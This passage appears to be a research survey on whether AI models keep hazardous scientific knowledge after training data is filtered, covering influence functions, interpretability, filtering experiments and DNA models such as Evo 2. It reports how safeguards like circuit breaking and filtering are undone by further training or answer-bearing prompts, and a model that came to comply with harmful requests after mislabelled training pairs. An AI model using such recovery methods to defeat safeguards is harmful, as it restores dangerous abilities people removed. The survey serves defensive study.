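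A real model's Hessian would have billions of rows and columns, one for each weight, so researchers approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of language models. The score therefore best describes how sensitive the trained model is to slightly more training on the document, which may differ from the effect of leaving the document out.

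### What two Cohere models drew on

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how language models recall facts with how they reason. They studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining itself, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

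Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A typical factual question was about the name and height of the tallest mountain in the world. The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model answered half correctly. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics that the models could do reliably with a written chain of thought. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one also solved linear equations.

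For the reasoning questions, a document that strongly influenced the working for one slope problem usually influenced the others too, even though the numbers differed. This pattern appeared in three of the four combinations of model and task. Most pairs of factual questions showed little or no such correlation and drew on mostly separate documents. The correlation also mostly disappeared for questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, so similar wording is unlikely to explain the result.

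After adjusting for the amount of information in each answer, Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers. The total influence also varied more across factual questions than across reasoning questions. They infer that factual answers depend on specific, infrequent documents, which a random sample may or may not contain, whereas reasoning draws on a more general set.

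Next, they looked for each question's answer in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found a complete answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. They counted an answer as complete even if its steps were in different documents, as they were both times.

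For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find the result of at least one reasoning step in the data, in documents ranked outside the top 500. The highly ranked documents often demonstrated a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included a document that showed how to calculate a slope, such as a short JavaScript function or a textbook exercise with the formula. The smaller model's top 100 included one for 16 of the 20.

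For the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total positive influence on reasoning than on factual answers, so the influence on reasoning was not spread thinly across the whole collection. Ruis and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they allow that the difference could be noise.

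The main weakness is that the rankings cover only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. If the models relied on reasoning examples too rare to appear in it, the rankings would show only the less important documents. The researchers consider this unlikely because the top documents were so relevant and the task was so basic. They also left out the fine-tuning data and the parts of the network that move information between words. In a separate check on a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model, removing the most influential fine-tuning documents lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

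### What this predicts for a dangerous answer

The study suggests that if a model memorised a hazardous answer, the most influential documents should include some that state it, and those documents should matter little for other questions. If the model inferred the answer, documents that demonstrate a method should rank highly, both for that question and for others that need the same method. These might be textbooks and standard laboratory protocols. These predictions extrapolate from school mathematics to experimental science, and Ruis and colleagues call for tests on other kinds of reasoning.

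The Tarrow cloth example fits neither pattern well. The two facts a model needs to infer the colour may each appear in only a few documents. The top-ranked documents might then be specific and rare, as they are for a factual question, but none would contain the conclusion. This kind of recombination could be the most worrying case for a developer who filters data, and a study of slopes and arithmetic provides little evidence about it.

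The absence of the answer from the top documents also does not show that the model inferred it. For the 35-billion-weight model, the answer was missing from the top 500 for 70% of the factual questions, which call for recall rather than reasoning. The model got some of these questions wrong, however, and the sample left out most of the training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which influential examples supported a factual answer without stating the fact. They made the answer more likely by teaching the model about the people, places or relations involved. For Tarrow cloth, such examples might be texts about other fabrics that turn green. An investigator who saw only those texts could easily mistake a memorised answer for an inferred one.

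### Following the computation inside the model

The remaining approach is to examine what happens inside the network when the model answers, without using the training data. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as it completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could reach the answer, Austin, by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

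A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated functions. The team therefore built a substitute for part of the network from 30 million artificial units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They then used the method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* to draw a graph of how the active features affected one another and the final word. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both routes at once.

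The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence that the intermediate step was real, and it supports the behavioural finding that models can sometimes join two facts without writing out their reasoning.

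A graph of this kind could show whether the model reached a hazardous answer through intermediate facts or went straight to it, but not which documents taught the model those facts. A direct route would not prove that the model had memorised the answer from a source, because it might be retrieving a conclusion it had inferred during training, as the GPT-3.5 model that identified City 50337 seems to have done.

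The method also fails often. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The question about Dallas takes only one word to answer, whereas a technical answer may run to several pages.

### Checking influence against retraining

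Two groups have tested influence functions by changing the training data. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small models of about 67 million weights on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They wanted to know which sentences a model learns a grammatical rule from, for example that "most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct and "noticed herself" is not. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it directly and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained the models without those 60,000.

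Removing the sentences picked out by influence scores lowered accuracy for every phenomenon, by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test questions lowered accuracy less, so searching for similar wording was a poor substitute for influence scores.

Dai and colleagues also give a reason to expect filters to miss relevant text. Before they set any sentences aside, those that directly contained a given grammatical phenomenon made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and less than 19% for all but one phenomenon. Most of the useful evidence was indirect, often from sentences that shared part of the relevant grammatical structure. Grammar may be unusually favourable for learning from indirect evidence, however, because almost every sentence carries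 some information about it, while few carry any about a particular dye.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen fact or grammatical feature. Where removing the sentences removed the knowledge, they checked whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or feature, and the results varied with the task, the size of the model and the method.

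This test works only if the knowledge comes from particular examples. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that no set of examples fully isolates something a model acquired by combining what it learned elsewhere, and they chose their facts and grammatical features to avoid this. Their results therefore show how well influence functions find the sources of memorised knowledge, but not how well they work for recombined knowledge.

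Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned four open-weight models and used influence scores to find the examples that should most affect whether a model declines unanswerable questions. They then deleted those examples, or doubled their weight, and trained again. An influence function is supposed to predict the effects of such changes, but the effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the opposite direction. Keeping the same questions but rewriting the answers changed the models' behaviour much more, and more than rewriting random examples did.

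The scores therefore identified examples that mattered in some way, but they did not reliably predict the effect of removing them. Luo and colleagues studied a habit in how already pretrained models respond, whereas Dai and colleagues trained models from scratch and tested grammar. With so many differences, it is hard to say why only one group found that removal had a large effect.

Scoring whole documents may be part of the trouble. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on a small model that produced toxic text. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Some documents scored highly because of common function words or a single odd word in a harmless passage. When the researchers worked with short clusters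 of words instead, toxicity fell by a factor of at least four.

An investigator also cannot measure the combined influence of many similar sources, such as the fifty documents on Tarrow cloth, by adding up their scores, because the influence of a group of documents can differ from the sum of their separate influences.

### Different methods, different suspects

Someone investigating a dangerous answer would also have to choose an attribution method, and the choice could change the list of documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Between them, the methods used gradients (as influence functions do), the model's internal states, a separate model's measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and shared words.

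Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well in their rankings, but methods that used different kinds agreed little. The level of agreement between different kinds depended on the task, though the pattern was much the same across models. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the methods measure different, partly overlapping things, and that a full account may require several of them. A document that ranks highly under one method is therefore a lead to follow up. A high ranking under a different kind of method strengthens the case, but both methods could still be responding to the same irrelevant resemblance.

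Developers may be able to build models that are easier to trace. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained to connect each part of its output to words in the prompt, to more than 33,000 labelled concepts and to training data. The company says the model scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The model uses the concepts to calculate each word, which should make explanations based on them more trustworthy. It links output to training data by retrieving similar text, so those links need the same check as other similarity-based methods.

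### From harmful behaviour to hazardous knowledge

Searches of papers from 2025 onward found no study that traces a model's hazardous scientific answers back to pretraining documents. Such a study may exist, particularly inside a company. An outside group would need a model that has the knowledge, access to its full training data and a lot of computing power. Publishing the results would also be risky, because anyone with a list of the documents that gave a model a dangerous ability could train another model on them. Matlin and colleagues point out that maps linking training documents to abilities could help someone concentrate harmful skills in a model.

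The closest result concerns a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, which complied with some harmful requests that an earlier version had refused. The change came from a stage of post-training on 378,341 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri represented the change as a direction in the model's internal states, then looked for training pairs that pushed the model in that direction. In many of the top-ranked pairs, a harmful response was wrongly marked as better than a refusal.

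They checked the result by retraining. On a set of 120 test requests, the original model gave a harmful response 7.6% of the time. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut this to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.7%. Keeping the top-ranked pairs but swapping their labels cut it to 1.7%. A gradient-based method did better than theirs when only 3,000 pairs were removed, but much worse when 30,000 were.

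This is good causal evidence about the model's willingness to help, rather than its knowledge. The flawed pairs taught the model to comply where it had previously refused, and correcting them would not remove whatever it had learned about the subject in pretraining. Tracing that knowledge would mean searching billions of documents instead of a few hundred thousand pairs. Checking the result would also be harder, because Xiao and Aranguri could restart from a checkpoint saved just before the stage that caused the problem, while a test of pretraining documents has to repeat pretraining.

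## What do language models still know after dangerous documents are filtered out?

At least three groups have repeated pretraining without the suspect documents, an expensive test that attribution methods are meant to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out material close to weapons topics, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The filtered models all did worse on the removed subject, but how much they seemed to keep depends heavily on how the researchers tested them.

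### What the word list removed

O'Brien and colleagues built their list of 6,178 technical terms by having a language model pick out specialised vocabulary from 15,231 scientific papers that the WMDP team had marked as close to the hazardous topic. The model then reviewed the terms and kept those that were relevant on their own. The researchers also required at least 40% of a term's occurrences to be in the marked papers rather than in papers on general biology.

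On its own, the list removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% of those in the second stage, which consisted of 50 billion tokens with more science. For another model, a classifier reviewed the second-stage documents that the list had flagged and restored about half of them, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required for training, even when the classifier was used in both stages. The filtering was crude, however, and removed an encyclopaedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

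Removing this much text did little harm to the models' general abilities. The table gives scores for the unfiltered model, the model filtered with the list alone, and the model for which the classifier reviewed the second stage. MMLU has exam-style questions on 57 subjects, and PIQA tests physical common sense. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

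| Test | Unfiltered | List alone | List and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target topic, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Target topic, fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The seven-point gain on LAMBADA is probably not a benefit of filtering. Extra training on multiple-choice questions also raised LAMBADA scores by 8 to 10 points in both a filtered and an unfiltered model, so the scores seem to change for reasons unrelated to the removed topic.

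A model would need ordinary biology to infer an answer that filtering had removed. It could lose much of that knowledge with little effect on its MMLU average, because the researchers count only 4 of the benchmark's 57 subjects as biology or close to it.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

In the two rows on the target topic, the filtered models retained much more of the unfiltered model's performance on multiple choice than on fill-in questions. On multiple choice, where guessing gives 25%, the model filtered with the list alone retained (35.4 − 25) / (43.0 − 25), or 58%, of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. The model with the classifier retained 50%. On the fill-in questions, the list-only model retained nothing and the model with the classifier retained 16%.

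Both tests use WMDP's biology questions, though not exactly the same selection. Only the multiple-choice version lists the possible answers in the prompt. For the Tarrow question, it would list "green", "red", "black" and "no change", and the model would choose a letter. The fill-in version, which researchers call a cloze test, scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options or favour one for being more detailed than the rest. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "both A and C" as an option.

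Seeing the answer options helps a model a lot in guessing the right one. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full set of biology questions, and neither filtered model scored that high. The multiple-choice scores in the table cover only the 868 questions left after the researchers removed the 405 easiest to guess.

Models can still guess some answers in the supposedly robust set without seeing the questions. The best of the three models that answered from the options alone chose correctly on 54.67% of the original 1,273 questions, or 696. Removing the 405 questions that all three answered correctly leaves 291 correct answers out of 868, or an estimated score of 34%. The same calculation gives 29% and 27% for the other two. The filtered models, which did see the questions, scored between 34% and 37% on this set across the four filter combinations tested.

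If the true floor is 27%, the model with the classifier retained about 44% of the above-chance score instead of 50%. If the floor is 34%, it retained almost none of it. Neither floor is quite right for these models. The three guessing models were much larger and may have been better at spotting cues, but the researchers chose which questions to drop based on which ones these models got right, which makes them look worse on the remaining questions than a new model would. The multiple-choice result therefore doesn't reliably show that half of the knowledge survived.

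However, guessing is hard to separate from knowledge. On the 405 dropped questions, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the two filtered models scored 49% and 57%. If those questions tested only the ability to spot long or well-worded options, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference. Some knowledge of the subject probably makes it easier to recognise which option reads like a true statement. Someone who knows about dyes but nothing about Tarrow cloth might still reject three answers about the cloth because they describe things that no dye does.

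A failed experiment offers more evidence of guessing. O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a filtered model false biology would lower its scores further. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP team's papers in two ways. One version changed technical names and figures in ways a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the specialised content with muddled school-level biology about the parts of a cell. When the researchers mixed these texts into the second stage of pretraining, the models' scores on the target topic often went up.

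False statements shouldn't teach a model true facts. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the test. But the instructions for the subtler version told Claude to leave common-knowledge biology unchanged, so the models may have learned some correct biology from those passages and used it to rule out wrong options. That would be closer to inference than to guessing, but we can't tell from the scores which happened.

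The fill-in format avoids most of these problems but is harder for every model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model of similar size, scored 72% on the full multiple-choice set and 46% on the fill-in questions. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored only 11 points above chance on the fill-in questions, so a partial loss is hard to measure. With 1,076 questions, luck can also move a score two or three points up or down. Given that margin, the model filtered with the list alone could have kept up to about a fifth of the unfiltered model's above-chance score without the test detecting it, and the other filtered model could have kept up to about two-fifths.

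### Is the knowledge missing or only hidden?

A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge doesn't prove that a model lacks that knowledge, because the test may not bring it out. Suppressed knowledge tends to return quickly after a little more training, whereas a model that never learned the facts has to learn them from scratch. Tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives this further training, is therefore useful evidence about what the weights contain.

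O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on 305 million tokens of papers about the target topic, for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. All the models' scores rose, but the filtered models remained noticeably below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, failed much sooner. An unfiltered model protected this way returned to its old scores after a little training. Even general encyclopaedia text weakened the protection, though it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

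This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned the facts. It is weaker evidence about inference, because the additional papers stated the answers directly and gave the models no particular practice at working them out.

O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a high barrier. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good documents may be scarcer, given what the WMDP questions and datasets cost to produce, but they haven't measured how document quality affects the result.

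The researchers also have a hypothesis about why filtering worked here when other teams had found that filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make models safer. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, so removing that part removes the facts. Habits such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests need no precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up almost anywhere. The researchers tested two models with 1.7 billion weights from one of those teams. The one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests than the other, and it was easier to lead astray with examples in the prompt.

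If the hypothesis is right, filtering for facts should stop working when ordinary textbooks together imply the answer, because the answer then doesn't depend on a small part of the training data.

### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering had little effect on how well the models could use a text they were given. For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, a non-expert would find hard, and anyone could answer after reading the abstract. They also asked Claude not to make the correct option the longest.

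The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and nearly matched the unfiltered model with them. The researchers suggest that the unfiltered model had an advantage because it could draw on what it already knew as well as on the abstract.

Circuit breaking does interfere with open-book answers, so it covered this gap. Combining it with filtering also gave better protection against several other attempts to extract the knowledge. But none of the defences worked against further training combined with the open-book format.

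The filtered models had therefore lost facts but kept most of their ability to understand and use such facts when given them. Recombination depends on this ability, because a model that can't follow one technical passage is unlikely to be able to combine two. The test doesn't show that the filtered models can combine facts, though, because each abstract contained the whole answer and the model only had to find it. A harder version could split the necessary information between two abstracts, so that neither was enough alone. For Tarrow cloth, one text could describe the weavers' dye and the other what salt water does to it.

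### Anthropic's surviving two-thirds

Chen and colleagues used a classifier instead of a word list to score each pretraining document for harmfulness, and removed the documents that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They built the filtered set from a larger initial pool so that both models had the same number of examples.

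At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 67\%$$

This confirms that the reported 33% reduction is a third of the above-chance score. The company gives a margin of 0.4 points on each accuracy. At the extremes of both margins, the retained share could be from 59% to 75%.

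The experiment can't show that the model inferred the missing answers by recombining other facts, even though two-thirds sounds like a lot of surviving knowledge. A score can survive filtering for four reasons, and the experiment excludes none of them.

The filter very likely missed relevant documents. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that caused no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities, and the filter kept everything that scored below it. They had also measured their classifiers' accuracy on documents written by language models, but this was a poor guide to how well the classifiers filtered real pretraining data. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on the artificial documents, but when the researchers added it as a second check on the first classifier's decisions, the resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained without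 any filtering. They suggest this happened because real pretraining documents differ from the artificial ones. They looked through samples of what their classifier had flagged and found the kind of material they wanted to remove, but those samples can't be used to estimate how much it missed.

The same gap means that harmless-looking documents stating part of an answer may remain in the filtered data. Nobody appears to have searched for them, and searching a pretraining collection of this size would take considerable work.

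Guessing alone could explain the filtered model's entire score. The longest option is right on 46% of WMDP's biology questions, so a model that knows nothing about the subject could reach 30.8% by picking the longest option on 28% of questions and choosing at random on the rest. The unfiltered model may also have benefited from such cues. If a model with no relevant knowledge could score 30%, the retained share would fall from 67% to (30.8 − 30) / (33.7 − 30), or 22%. Chen and colleagues do not report results on a fill-in version of the test, which would help to settle this.

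The remaining possibility is inference, which the experiment neither detects nor rules out. The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on ordinary chemistry and biology, so it still had the kind of knowledge from which a model might infer an answer. But the unfiltered model was fairly weak, with a score of 33.7% (the company describes its size only as "medium"), and models like it are poor at combining facts without writing out their reasoning.

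The *Deep Ignorance* fill-in results are more informative on this point because the models did not score clearly above chance when they couldn't see the answer options. Their scores were this low even though some relevant documents surely slipped through that filter too and the models retained plenty of ordinary science knowledge.

### Removing words instead of documents

When an otherwise harmless page contains one sentence on the removed subject, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the page or keep the sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford studied how much such fragments matter.

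Radford had met the problem years earlier. He and his colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model released in 2019, on web pages filtered to keep only English, yet it could still produce some basic French. It had learned this from scraps of French that the filter hadn't removed, such as a French saying quoted in the middle of an English paragraph.

Filtering out whole documents can leave a lot of medical text behind. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, their classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, but a document filter marked only 18% as medical. By these counts, at least 59% of the documents contained some medical text and would have passed the filter. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the classifier makes mistakes. The filter would also have removed a lot of non-medical text, since only about half of the tokens in the documents it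 marked were medical.

The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and tried two ways of filtering individual tokens. In the first, the model could use a medical token as context but was not trained to predict it. In the second, a placeholder replaced the token, so the model never saw it. They compared both methods with document filtering and with no filtering.

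On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine, but the token filters slightly lowered biology scores. The models also answered common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. Token filtering cut correctness to about a tenth of the unfiltered model's level, while document filtering reduced it less.

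The wrong answers suggest what a model does when it lacks the facts. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with placeholders answered that a cold involves a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Asked whether lung cancer can be cured, it recommended regular lung cleaning and maintenance. The first answer fills the gap with the ordinary meaning of "cold", and the second with a familiar kind of advice. In a loose sense the model is combining things it learned in training, but it has no way to detect that the result is nonsense.

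### A penalty that grows with size

Rathi and Radford expressed the loss of medical ability in terms of training compute so that they could compare models of different sizes. They measured how badly a filtered model predicted medical text, then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same level. The compute slowdown is the ratio of the filtered model's training compute to that amount.

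When medical tokens were replaced with placeholders, the largest models needed more than 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, they needed about 30 times as much.

Both numbers grew with the size of the models. To see why, suppose that the prediction error on medical text falls with computing *C* as *aC*<sup>−α</sup> for unfiltered models and as *bC*<sup>−β</sup> for filtered ones. The researchers found that the filtered models improved more slowly, so β is smaller than α. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the ratio gives

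$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_{\text{filtered}}^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

Because β is smaller than α, the exponent on the right is positive and the slowdown grows with model size. If β were half of α, for example, using 100 times as much computing would make the slowdown 10 times larger. If α and β were equal, the slowdown would be the same at every size. A likely reason for the growth is that a larger model can learn more from the medical text it reads, and the filtered model has very little of it.

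The figure of 7,000 describes how well a model predicts the words of medical articles. This depends partly on vocabulary and style, and a model that has only seen placeholders will be bad at both. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model is 7,000 times less able to answer a medical question.

This trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through, so filtering would become less effective as models grew. In their experiments, even a small increase in the share of mislabelled tokens made the filter much less effective, and starting to filter only after 40% of training made it about ten times less effective.

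Comparing document filtering with token filtering helps interpret other experiments. If a model keeps some medical ability after document filtering but loses most of it when stray medical tokens are also removed from the remaining documents, those tokens explain the surviving ability better than inference from harmless facts does. But removing tokens may also prevent inference, since a token filter aimed at dyes would delete "quennel" even from the texts on weaving.

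A filter could also miss text that improves a model's ability in a subject without being about that subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this possibility for their own classifier, which they trained to recognise medical content. Their ideal filter would remove any text that contributes to the unwanted ability, perhaps by using influence scores, but it would then be hard to separate dangerous knowledge from ordinary science.

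### Tests that leave no room for reasoning

None of these experiments properly tested whether a model could rebuild a removed answer step by step. O'Brien and colleagues left out the training that turns a model into a usable assistant, because their tests required only a single short answer. The fill-in format rules out written reasoning, because the model only assigns probabilities to ready-made answers. Chen and colleagues measured which option the model picked. Rathi and Radford let their models write freely, but the models had at most 1.8 billion weights, and the health questions they answered mostly called for known facts.

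Some questions in WMDP also test recall rather than inference, because they are about what a particular study observed. A model can't reliably infer a laboratory observation from textbooks. Scoring at chance on such questions therefore shows that a model lacks the findings, but not that it would fail on questions whose answers follow from facts it still has.

The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model was modest by design, as the researchers stopped adding training data once it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test. Larger models tend to be better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning, and written reasoning helps far more than size does. A chance-level score from a model with 6.9 billion weights that must answer at once is therefore a poor guide to what a leading model could infer from the same filtered data with time to think. For Rathi and Radford, one consolation is that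 a model forced to reason at length about a subject it never studied would give a monitor much more text to check.

A better experiment would ask the model two sets of questions about the removed topic, both with and without written reasoning. Answers to the first set would follow from facts left in the filtered data, though no document there would state them, while answers to the second would depend on findings that nobody could deduce. If written reasoning raised scores on the first set but left scores on the second at chance, the best explanation would be that the model had combined the remaining facts, because better guessing or missed documents should have raised scores on both.

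O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so other groups could try part of this experiment without paying for pretraining. A positive result would be striking in models this small, but a negative result would settle little because they may be too weak to reason well about anything technical. The experiment would then have to be repeated with a filtered model that can already solve equally hard problems in subjects that weren't filtered out.

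## Does filtering work for models trained on DNA?

Models trained on DNA offer a rough test of whether a filtered model can reach conclusions that its remaining data does not state. A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, with no description of what it does. If a model trained only on such strings carries information about how a mutation affects a virus, it must have generalised from patterns in other sequences, because nothing in its training data states the effect.

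### What Evo 2 learns

Evo 2 is a genome language model developed by the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and the chip company NVIDIA, with several universities. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), it was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) from over 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans, and from DNA collected in the environment. The developers released the model's weights, code and training data.

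The training task is the one used for text: predict the next letter from the letters before it. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, explain that the model learns patterns shaped by natural selection this way. A mutation that breaks an essential protein tends to kill or weaken the organism, so few surviving genomes contain it, and the model learns to find it unlikely. Researchers can therefore score a sequence *x* of length *L* by adding up the log-probabilities of its letters:

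$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1})$$

Suppose the model gives the usual letter at one position in a plant gene a probability of 0.9 and a mutated letter 0.01. If the rest of the sequence is equally likely either way, the mutation lowers the score by ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, which suggests that it harms the plant. The same ability has medical uses. Arc Institute reports that in tests on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling benign mutations from potentially harmful ones.

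### Why the developers left out some viruses

The developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as animals, plants and fungi) from the training data. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Arc Institute says the exclusion was for ethical and safety reasons, and that the team made sure the model would not return productive answers about the excluded pathogens.

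A chatbot's developer can also train the model to refuse requests. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), refusal training suits genome models poorly because they mostly process sequences rather than requests in words. Their developers therefore have to rely more on the choice of training data.

Other teams have made different choices about viral data. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, filtered out viral sequences, and the web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, rejects certain viral sequences. The paper's own team trained on viruses, judging the risk low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its data infect humans.

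Exclusion does have an effect. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, cite the developers' own tests, in which leaving out viral proteins noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on virus benchmarks, and Evo 2 was poor at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. (Two of the paper's authors, Jassi Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, also worked on Evo 2.)

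### What BioRiskEval measured

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined how much the exclusion had removed. They built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and ran it on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

The first test uses perplexity, which is exp(−*S*/*L*) in the notation above, to measure how well the model predicts the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Perplexity is 4 if the model gives all four letters equal probability at every position, and 1 if it predicts every letter correctly with certainty.

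The second test uses 16 published sets of laboratory measurements, covering 156,178 mutations, and measures how closely the model's ranking of the mutations matches the experimental ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers ignored the sign, so a perfectly reversed order would also count as 1. The third test compares predictions of virulence, or how severe a virus is, with 369 published measurements of influenza A in mice.

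### From one species to another

Biologists group related species into a genus and related genera into a family. Lions and leopards belong to one genus, while the domestic cat belongs to another genus in the same family. Wei and colleagues used these ranks to test how far knowledge of one virus extends to its relatives.

Further training restored some of the ability that the exclusion had removed. To see how far the recovery extended, Wei and colleagues left one species out of the additional data and measured the model's perplexity on that species. In both cases they tried, perplexity fell to about the level for harmless bacterial DNA from the original training set. The recovery was much weaker when they left out a whole genus. In one family, perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and in the other it did not fall significantly.

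As the researchers acknowledge, the result for species is less surprising than it may sound, because species in the same genus are usually very similar. A close relative's genome is more like a reworded copy of the missing document than a separate fact from which the model could infer its contents. This part of the study is therefore closer to the fifty documents on Tarrow cloth than to recombination.

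*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found the drop between genera, in a much larger comparison of 66 nucleotide models on 58,314 viral sequences. The models had to place each virus in its taxonomic group and identify the kind of organism it infects. Performance fell sharply when the test viruses came from genera absent from the examples used to train the models for the task, and when they were discovered later than those examples. The variety of organisms in the pretraining data mattered more than model size, so making a filtered model larger may do less to undo the filtering than adding relatives of the missing organisms to its pretraining data.

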